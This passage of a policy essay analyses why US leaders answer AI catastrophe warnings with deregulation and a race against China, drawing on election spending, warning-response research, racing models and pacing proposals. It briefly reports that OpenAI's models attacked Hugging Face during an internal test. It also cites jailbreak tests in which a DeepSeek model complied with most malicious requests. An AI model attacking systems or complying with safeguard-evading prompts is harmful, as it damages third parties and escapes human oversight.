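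A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that the network raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to a nonprofit linked to the network on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Anthropic's gift could still free other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei personally gave $1 million.

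Meta built its own committees for state elections, apparently because it feared a patchwork of state AI laws (The Decoder, *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*). It later took back $25 million of the money (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*). The spending figures for the other two networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

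| Network | What it wants | Money in the 2026 elections | Record in races for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Spent at least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Stricter safeguards | Spent over $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Meta's committees | AI-friendly state politicians | Received $65 million from Meta, which took back $25 million | Not applicable |

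Leading the Future gave mostly to candidates in safe seats, so the win rates are weak evidence of influence. Its most conspicuous effort was in a Democratic primary in New York in June, where it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

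The attack on Bores may still have shown other politicians that regulating AI could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising. It also led OpenAI employees to protest and Brockman to drop a planned second gift of $25 million. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Some recipients did not adopt their donors' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulation that its funders oppose. Money is probably more useful for blocking a law than for changing politicians' views. A bill in Congress must pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto, so a donor who wants to block a law needs to win over far fewer people than a donor who wants one passed.

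Leading the Future cannot have shaped Trump's original policy, because he revoked Biden's order seven months before the network existed. Technology billionaires had spent heavily to win Trump's favour by then, but the link between their donations and his AI policy is inferred from timing. That inference is risky because a large donor may also support slowing AI development. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, more than either AI network, yet he welcomed Amodei's call for pacing.

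### Party identity and the comparison with climate

Trump has paired warnings about AI with warnings about climate change, which he called a "con job" at the United Nations in September 2025. The pairing encourages Republicans to see worry about AI as a Democratic concern. It also links the AI warnings to giving governments and international bodies more power, a remedy many Republicans dislike.

People who dislike a remedy may come to doubt the problem. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this in *Solution Aversion* (2014) by showing Americans a scientific forecast of rising temperatures. Among Republicans, 22% agreed with the forecast when the proposed remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was technology supplied by the free market. Democrats' answers hardly changed. If Trump reacts to AI in the same way, his dislike of regulation could be one reason he disbelieves the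 warnings, though nothing he has said establishes that.

AI has not yet divided voters as climate change has. In November 2025 the Pew Research Center found that nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). AI researchers also disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, whereas climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet.

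*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that several Republicans, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, nevertheless could not distance themselves from Trump's opposition to regulation. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas changed course and announced a halt to new data-centre permits. After Abbott lost, Trump wrote that he would have won if he had not become a "RINO", or Republican in name only, in his last six months. Trump did not mention data centres, so the link between his remark and the permit halt is a guess based on timing.

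### When do governments heed warnings?

Governments ignored many warnings before AI. In *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (2010), Christoph Meyer, Florian Otto and colleagues studied warnings of war and mass killing and argued that a lack of "political will" explains too little. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade officials, who have to notice it, believe it and rank it above other demands. Officials are more likely to do so when they trust the source and it identifies something they can do.

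In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, two former American national security officials, examine disasters that an expert had foreseen, including Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They find that leaders tend to reject a warning when nothing like the predicted disaster has happened before, when nobody is clearly responsible for responding, or when the response conflicts with their ideology. The book also discusses warnings about AI as ones that might prove right.

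| Condition for heeding a warning | Source | How far AI developers' warnings meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders notice it | Meyer and colleagues | Fully, at least since 2023 |
| They trust the people giving it | Meyer and colleagues | Partly, because the companies have money at stake |
| It points to a step they can take | Meyer and colleagues | Poorly in 2023, much better since Amodei's 2026 proposals |
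| It outranks other demands | Meyer and colleagues | Rarely, against growth, prices and China |
| Something similar has happened before | Clarke and Eddy | Only on a small scale, as at Hugging Face |
| Somebody is clearly responsible | Clarke and Eddy | Partly, since Trump created the Super Intelligence Force |
| The response fits the leader's ideology | Clarke and Eddy | Poorly for Trump, better for Biden and the EU |

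Trump's June 2026 order on AI hacking fits this account well. It responded to a demonstrated danger, gave the work to an obvious agency and relied on a voluntary remedy. Pacing meets none of those conditions as clearly. If the account is right, repeating the warning more forcefully will do little, and developers would do better to propose remedies that leaders can accept.

However, Clarke and Eddy chose mainly cases in which the person giving the warning was right, so their list doesn't show how many false alarms looked the same beforehand. An ignored warning about AI could be correct or a false alarm.

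### What the midterms tested

If leaders ignore warnings because voters do not reward caution, they should start to listen when candidates who favor caution win elections. Many of the candidates who won in November 2026 had promised to restrain the AI industry, although few of them talked mainly about catastrophe.

Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan, came closest to the developers' warnings by calling for a "full-on pause" in frontier development because technology was outpacing safety. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned human extinction after his victory. Others focused on data centres. Annie Andrews, who won a Senate seat in South Carolina, proposed a two-year ban on building them, and Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in Texas, promised to halt approvals until the legislature passed protections.

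Voters also decided directly on data centres in 41 local ballot measures and sided against the industry in all but one, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, though other trackers' counts differ. These votes are the clearest evidence of what people wanted, because no candidate or party name was attached to them. But they were held in places where somebody had already organised a campaign, and they were about data centres rather than warnings of an AI catastrophe.

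In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for the House. But the issue ranked last of the poll's five, far behind corruption (90%) and the cost of living (89%), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. They could have had lost jobs, electricity bills or extinction in mind, so we can't tell from this how many share Coxon's fears.

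Exit polls also cannot show that AI changed the result. Most opponents of local data centres voted for Democrats, but many would have done so anyway. Most Republican voters opposed the centres too, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Abbott's defeat is equally ambiguous, since voters may have doubted his late conversion or cared more about petrol prices and the war with Iran.

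The lobbyist Greta Joynes said that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where the Republican Party needed it to, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

Trump did not change course. He blamed his party's candidates and high petrol prices, and posted a picture of a red hat with the word "VETO" on it (Kerr, 2026, *Trump says he was 'a little bit surprised' after Democrats' big win*). Later that week he said he was "100% in favor" of superintelligence and that only "foolish leadership" would refuse the riches it brings. He also blamed Democrats for the fall in share prices, which he told Americans had shrunk their retirement savings (The Daily Beast, *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders*). The constitution bars him from running again, so he has less to fear from voters than the Republicans in Congress do.

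### Why voters' caution had little effect before

Americans were already cautious about AI before 2026. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slowed down. A politician could safely ignore that majority as long as few people in it would change their vote over AI.

AI began to influence how people voted when the industry affected their electricity bills. AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers Looms Over 2026* (2025) describes how Georgia Democrats defeated two Republicans on the state's utility commission in November 2025, after a campaign about electricity prices and the demands of data centres. A town can refuse permission for a data centre, but it has no power over how a company in San Francisco trains a model, and voters worried about that had few candidates to choose between on that issue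 until 2026.

Electoral pressure could therefore produce a different slowdown from the one Amodei wants. A member of Congress can satisfy angry constituents by restricting data centres without changing how frontier models are tested. A broad ban on building data centres might even weaken the American lead that Amodei wants to use for safety work.

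## How does a race with a rival turn a warning into a reason for speed?

A leader who fears slower growth or angry donors might still slow AI down if the danger looked great enough. Fear of losing to a rival is harder to outweigh, because a warning that AI is extremely powerful also makes losing look worse.

In testimony to the Senate in July 2023, Amodei warned of "extraordinarily grave threats to U.S. national security" within two to three years, but said that a pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, quotes both remarks in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He thinks that describing the danger this way encourages governments to speed up rather than regulate.

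### The steps of the argument

The case for speed has five steps, although politicians rarely set them all out:

1. AI will decide which country is the most powerful.
2. A hostile rival is close behind.
3. Safety rules slow us down but do not slow the rival.
4. The rival's victory would be worse than the extra danger of going fast.
5. Therefore we should go fast.

The developers' warnings support the claim that AI is decisive. If a technology could escape from its makers and threaten humanity, it could presumably also help to defeat an army. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's version of the claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as an example of race thinking. Amodei wrote in his September essay that Chinese projects that avoided accidents would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven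 drones.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that "leading in AI" could mean many things. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. A better model also can't produce drones without minerals, energy and trained engineers. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI could escape human control while treating China's AI as a weapon that China would control. That charge is only partly fair, because Amodei wrote that a Chinese project might cause an accident, or might avoid one and then dominate its rivals. It applies better to politicians who talk about winning and never mention losing control of AI.

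There is better evidence that China is close behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models have trailed the most advanced American models by about seven months on average. But China could be close behind without racing, and Rendall and colleagues think that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

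Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, relied on the claim that rules slow companies down when he said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Sacks made the comparison with China explicit that January, when he wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". This step in the argument fails if American rules barely slow companies down, or if Chinese rules slow companies just as much.

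Of the steps in this argument, politicians explain least why losing to China would be worse than the added danger of moving faster. The possibility that China might win does not establish how much extra danger is worth accepting to prevent it. Whether to agree to the developers' request depends on that amount, which cannot be determined from a warning about how powerful AI will be.

### A rule for choosing between speed and caution

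A leader could compare the two dangers with a simple rule. Speed is the better choice when:

*rise in accident risk × loss from an accident < fall in the rival's chance of winning × loss from the rival's victory*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that speed raises the risk of a catastrophic accident from 5% to 10% and cuts the rival's chance of winning from 30% to 10%. Because speed adds 5 percentage points of accident risk and removes 20 points of defeat risk, it is the better choice if defeat is more than a quarter as bad as an accident. If the leader scores the harm of an accident at 100 and of defeat at 40, speed adds 5 to the expected harm from an accident and removes 8 from the expected harm from defeat. If he scores defeat at only 20, speed removes just 4, so he should be cautious.

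If the accident is human extinction, the leader has to believe that living in a world dominated by China would be more than a quarter as bad as everyone dying. Some people do believe that, and others would find it absurd. They can't settle the disagreement with this rule, but they can use it to see that they disagree about how bad Chinese dominance would be compared with extinction.

Now suppose the leader thinks that speed adds no accident risk. The left side of the rule becomes zero, so any harm from a Chinese victory, however small, is enough to justify speed, and he no longer has to say how bad that victory would be. Denial and race framing support each other in this way, because denial removes the objection to speed and the rival provides a reason for it. Trump combined the two on 10 September, when he dismissed the risk of extinction and worried about losing instead. His "little gear"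 has a similar effect, because it would make the loss from an accident small.

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, however fast AI is developed, has no more reason to slow down than someone who denies the danger, because neither believes that slowing down would reduce the risk. Developers therefore need to persuade leaders both that AI is dangerous and that slowing down would make it safer. Amodei tries to show the second by describing what researchers could learn about alignment in an extra year or two.

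### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes the rival won't change its pace, but a rival may respond to American speed by speeding up. The accident risk then rises further, and the rival's chance of winning falls less. The table shows how much this could change the answer.

| What the leader expects from speed (illustrative figures) | Accident risk | Rival's chance of winning | Speed is better if defeat is |
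|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | Rises from 5% to 10% | Falls from 30% to 10% | More than a quarter as bad as an accident |
| No added danger | Stays at 5% | Falls from 30% to 10% | Bad at all |
| The rival copies most of the gains | Rises from 5% to 10% | Falls from 30% to 28% | More than 2.5 times as bad |
| The rival speeds up too | Rises from 5% to 15% | Falls from 30% to 25% | More than twice as bad |

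If the accident is extinction, few people would call defeat twice as bad, so the leader should reject speed in the last two cases.

A rival might also respond with force. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could judge the balance of power differently and go to war, each expecting to win. But they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence, making a surprise attack less tempting.

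An accident in one country could harm people everywhere, which is a reason both to race and to slow down. If Chinese developers are more careless than American ones, as Amodei believes, a Chinese victory could lead to an accident that kills Americans too, so the United States has a reason to stay ahead. But Chinese leaders would also lose from an accident in California, so both governments have a reason to prefer a slower race if each could trust the other to slow down.

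### A model of competing teams

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled both the rival's choices and accidents that harm everyone in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so its progress is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

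A team scores 1 if it wins safely. Every team scores 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team wins safely, each losing team scores 1 minus its *enmity*, a number between 0 and 1. An enmity of 0 means the team does not mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The team behind can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least 0.3 lower than the leader's. If its enmity is 1, it gains nothing from the leader's victory and will take any chance to overtake. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, so that the other team could not get ahead even with no safety, and at that level the chance of disaster is 70%.

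With enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. Letting the leader win is then worth 0.3 to the team behind (half of 0.6), and overtaking would be worth no more. If enmity is 0.3 or lower, the leader can be completely safe. In general, the highest safety a leader can choose without giving the team behind a reason to overtake is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

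A larger lead and a less hostile rival therefore let the leader take more precautions, but a policy that improves one can worsen the other. To take invented numbers, if chip restrictions raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. The Chinese government's reaction thus matters to Amodei's plan even if the restrictions work as intended.

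Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about the teams' skills can make the race more dangerous. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's skill can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both skills, the chance averages about 67%. This is because small leads are more common than large ones, and teams that know they are nearly level keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other until little is left.

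So published comparisons of American and Chinese AI systems might add to the pressure to race. But the model deals with information about the teams' skill, whereas Amodei's embedded evaluators would mainly provide information about safety. The model also assumes that the teams cannot make agreements, inspect each other or attack each other, that the first powerful AI decides everything, and that safety always slows development. Abiri disputes the last assumption.

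### Does deregulation help a country to win?

Abiri accepts that national security matters and asks whether removing safety rules improves it. He argues that deregulating to win makes sense only if three assumptions all hold:

- A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow companies down enough to matter.
- Getting there first brings more security than careless development takes away.

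Abiri cites Stanford University's 2025 AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to the spread of ideas through published research, open models and staff who change jobs, and to the quickly falling cost of matching a given model.

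These figures are now old, and they probably overstate how far China had caught up. When both countries' models approach full marks on a test, the gap in scores narrows even if one country's models remain better at harder work. Epoch's seven-month average suggests a lead has persisted. A lead of a few months might also be decisive if recursive self-improvement is real, since the country that starts first could pull away before the other reaches the same point. Abiri concedes that a year's superiority could justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits. So the developers' warning about self-improving AI, which they offer as a reason to slow down, is also one of the best replies to Abiri.

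His evidence that rules don't have to slow companies down comes mostly from other industries. America's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and companies began paying fees to fund it. A British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision cut the time they took to get authorised by 40%. He admits that bad rules can be costly, and cites an estimate that the American banking reforms of 2010 added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

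The drug example shows that a regulator with more money and clear deadlines can work faster, but not that review takes no time. Ten months is longer than the average gap between American and Chinese models. Abiri also points out that China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and that the Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. This is good evidence that Americans aren't the only ones who face rules, but it doesn't support the claim that rules cause no delay.

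Abiri's argument about delay is strongest for measures such as the Frontier Act's audits and incident reports. It supports pacing much less, because delay is the whole purpose of Amodei's proposed waiting period.

Abiri argues that unregulated racing would worsen security at every stage. It would soon give hostile states better tools for cyberattacks and propaganda, later spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually produce systems that nobody controls. Supporters of speed can answer that many of these tools will spread anyway, because American rules do not bind Chinese developers who publish their models. That answer is stronger for propaganda and hacking than for loss of control, because an American company that loses control of its own model adds to the danger whatever Chinese companies do.

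### Speed, pacing or agreement

People who agree that the United States and China are rivals in AI still reach different conclusions about what to do.

| Conclusion | What a leader has to believe | Whose cooperation it needs | What could ruin it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The added danger is small, or defeat is nearly as bad as a catastrophe | Nobody's | An accident, or a rival that keeps up anyway |
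| Pacing within a protected lead | The lead is real and large enough to spend | American companies, and allies that make chips and equipment | Theft, smuggling, or a slowdown longer than the lead |
| Agreement with the rival | The rival fears an accident too, and inspectors could detect cheating | The rival's | Secret development |

Amodei supports both pacing AI development and trying to reach an agreement. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects that kept going would otherwise pull ahead. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he said that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed", because his concern was a race between two equally matched countries. On this view, chip restrictions provide the time that safety work needs. His company, Anthropic, has made the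 same case to Congress. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap.

ChinaTalk argues that a lead of only seven months doesn't necessarily rule out a slowdown of a year or two, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, buy specialised training data months later at a lower price, and copy methods that American companies have already tested. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the American advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months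 and that distillation closes about half of that gap. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would slow down too.

This also changes the meaning of Abiri's evidence. If American advances quickly reach China, racing speeds up both countries and does little to widen the gap. For the same reason, an American slowdown would shrink the lead by less time than the slowdown lasts.

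The difference depends on the kind of slowdown. ChinaTalk expects that limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, would shrink the United States' lead considerably but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the public release of finished models for longer would have little effect on the lead, because Chinese developers could not copy models they could not access. But ChinaTalk acknowledges that this is not really pacing, since the companies would keep building more capable models in private. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a later release date would not have prevented the attack.

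These estimates are uncertain and could soon be out of date. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the protections keep working, the natural lead could widen. But a slowdown would then do less to slow China, because Chinese developers would already be relying more on their own work.

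Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the lead in months is the wrong measure. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. He calculates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable, because research does not speed up in proportion to computing power. The American company could therefore match its rival's pace with part of its computers and use the rest for safety and security. Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China.

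Parrack adds that racing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might not be much slower. He calls his analysis preliminary, and it assumes that pacing improves safety. It also depends on export controls working and on companies being able to stop China from stealing their models. Parrack says that frontier developers are not on track to protect themselves from a determined state, and that the lead is an illusion without such protection.

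Even if his calculations are right, the United States may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead the country would need before it could do so, and nobody gave her a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Each new sign of Chinese strength can then postpone the slowdown, even when it has little to do with the best models. For example, people point to China's huge electricity supply, although China lacks the advanced chips to use that power for computing. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. The United States could also try to extend its lead through recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei most wants to slow.

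A government could reduce this problem by stating how large a lead would be enough and how it would measure that lead. Amodei's request for a lead "as large as possible" makes the problem worse, because no lead ever meets that standard.

Protecting the lead over China also carries risks. American manufacturers need rare earth metals from China to make precision missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington has to be careful because Beijing can restrict those exports. He also said that American data centres rely on many Chinese components.

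Analysts disagree about how China would react to a much larger American lead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that the size of the lead is the main factor in how much the two countries race, and predicts less racing if the lead is bigger. Bauschard thinks that such a lead could look to China like "a closing window" and provoke an attack. Both could be right at different times, since a moderate lead might let the United States relax, while an overwhelming one that seemed about to become permanent might alarm Beijing. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has already accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

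Rendall and colleagues put more weight on agreement. They want the United States to improve safety both on its own and with China, and to avoid provoking a race. IFP recommends using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of checking compliance. Preparing these checks commits neither country to slowing down, so a leader who distrusts China can support it. An actual agreement would require much more trust, because each side would have to believe that the other was not secretly training a better model.

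### What happened when people played out the race

Researchers can't rerun the real race to compare these strategies, but they have simulated it. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, competing to build AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) collects the three lead facilitators' reflections on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

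Several of their observations contradict the idea of a race with one winner. Teams often reached transformative AI at the same time. Theft of models or technical secrets was among the most common events, so a lead could disappear quickly. Players running companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority inside the company. When one bloc pulled ahead, the other often used military action to stop it from deploying its AI. Interruptions to the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it and made the world less stable.

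Good outcomes in the games almost always required rivals to coordinate, but coordination was hard and usually came about only when governments imposed it. Even after teams had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. The facilitators came to think that a promise that each country could keep its own system of government was critical to success. Such a promise also made them more willing to accept a Chinese victory. Because the promise makes defeat less harmful, under the rule for choosing speed each side has less reason to take risks to avoid it.

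The games are fairly weak evidence about the real world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rely on what three people who ran the games remembered and thought important. The game puts players in conditions like a race, so it cannot show whether countries would race. It also assumes that transformative AI is possible, and one of its stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. A player who orders a military strike does not face the consequences. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to one of the other, so the presidents in these games may reflect the players' own politics more than how a real president would act.

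## Who promoted the race framing, and does it describe China?

Leaders who answer warnings about AI by pointing to China are repeating an argument that technology companies and defence officials have made in Washington since 2017. The companies and officials have used it to ask for different things, including public money, lighter regulation and limits on chip sales. China competes with the United States in AI, commercially and militarily, but the evidence that its government is trying to build superintelligence first is much weaker.

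### How the framing spread

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles noticed immediately. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the contractor Booz Allen and the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared the AI contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic.

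The American alarm began as a response to a real Chinese plan to lead the world in AI. Many people who have invoked China since then have treated it as a plan to build superintelligence before anyone else, which is a different goal.

| When | Who invoked China | What they wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, to US intelligence officials | Billions of dollars for OpenAI | OpenAI raised its billions privately, mostly from Microsoft at first |
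| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the Senate | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition | Congress passed no general privacy law, but a regulator fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 |
| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment | The Pentagon's AI request more than doubled by 2024, and Biden restricted chip sales in October 2022 |
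| 2024 | Opponents of California's safety bill, SB 1047 | Defeat of the bill | The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, in a newspaper advertisement | A five-point plan to win "the AI war" | Trump published *Winning the Race* six months later |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, in a submission to the White House | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training | Trump's plan backed the first two but did not settle the copyright question |

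Altman's pitch had the least evidence behind it. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that he told officials China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state effort to build human-level AI on the scale of the original atomic bomb project. When they asked for his source, he replied "I've heard things", according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project and that one official called the story a sales pitch. Altman may have believed a rumour, but he was using it to ask for public money.

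Zuckerberg told senators that restrictions could make American companies "fall behind Chinese competitors". He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Two years before this testimony, he had gone jogging around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.

Of the groups that promoted the race framing, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence is the most likely to have changed policy. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the industry. Jason Matheny, who served on the commission, was later part of the small group of officials and researchers who, according to WIRED, were behind the 2022 chip controls. He had also studied existential risk at Oxford, so at least one person in government brought with him both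 the fear of losing to China and the fear of an AI catastrophe.

In the other cases, the link between the lobbying and the result is weaker. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". But when Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected mainly that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not people used them for anything risky. Wang's advertisement appeared the day after he attended Trump's inauguration. Trump signed his order on AI dominance two days later, so Wang was probably encouraging a view the administration already held.

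In its submission, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to it, even its request to train on copyrighted work. Copyright does bear on competition with China, because Chinese developers may use books that American courts put off limits, but authors' rights are only distantly related to the balance of power.

Much of Transformer's history is based on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and leading critic of the race framing, and she may have picked the episodes that suit their case. Lobbying also can't fully explain why officials adopted the framing. Abiri notes that the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China" at a Senate hearing in May 2025. Axios reporters found that Biden's senior officials brought every background conversation back to the subject. Officials had security reasons of their own, and companies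 learned to appeal to them. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, who studies China at the think tank New America, told Transformer.

### The developers who warn also invoke the race

At the same hearing, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing human-level AI before authoritarian states do.

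Anthropic has made this case in the most detail. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the race was "ours to lose". As Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, described it, the two countries compete to build the most capable models, to spread their technology abroad, and to put AI to use in their economies and armed forces. He asked for four things:

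- stricter controls on AI chips, including no sales to China of Nvidia's powerful H200
- tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, matched by allies
- an end to remote use of American chips and frontier models by Chinese companies
- shared voluntary standards for trustworthy AI among friendly countries.

Chhabra, a former technology adviser in Biden's White House, told the Senate subcommittee that Biden had acted too slowly to protect the American lead. He listed misaligned behaviour among the dangers of Chinese models and asked developers to publish their safety tests, but he did not say that an American model might escape human control. He said much more about the danger of losing to China than about the danger Amodei describes in his essays.

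Anthropic was more careful in *2028*, a paper it published in May 2026. It objected to the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It also warned that a neck-and-neck contest would make safety harder, since companies would feel pressure to release models early and governments would hesitate to regulate. But elsewhere it called the contest for leadership "in large part a race for compute", meaning computing power.

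Anthropic proposed to address that danger by widening America's lead. It estimated that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could put American models 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and it expected China to engage more seriously on safety if the gap was large. It supported its doubts about Chinese developers by citing American government tests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests in those tests, compared with 8% for comparable American models.

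These results are a good reason to worry about misuse of Chinese models, but they provide little evidence about whether Chinese developers would be worse at controlling a far more capable system, which nobody yet knows how to do.

In May, Anthropic wanted a lead over China mainly so that democracies could write the rules for AI. By September, Amodei wanted to use part of that lead to develop AI more slowly. The two requests are compatible, but an official can accept the first without the second, as the leaders of both parties in the House have.

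### Two ways to beat China

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, also says it wants America to win. It calls export controls "misguided" and thinks the United States wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted stronger controls. The two camps disagree because they define victory differently.

| | Restrict sales | Sell |
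|---|---|---|
| Main supporters | Anthropic, and many officials under Biden | Nvidia, and David Sacks when he was Trump's AI adviser |
| What winning means | Having the most capable models, by a wide margin | Having most of the world run on American chips and software |
| What chip sales to China would do | Supply the one thing its developers lack | Keep its developers dependent on American suppliers |
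| Commercial interest | Weaker Chinese rivals | More customers |

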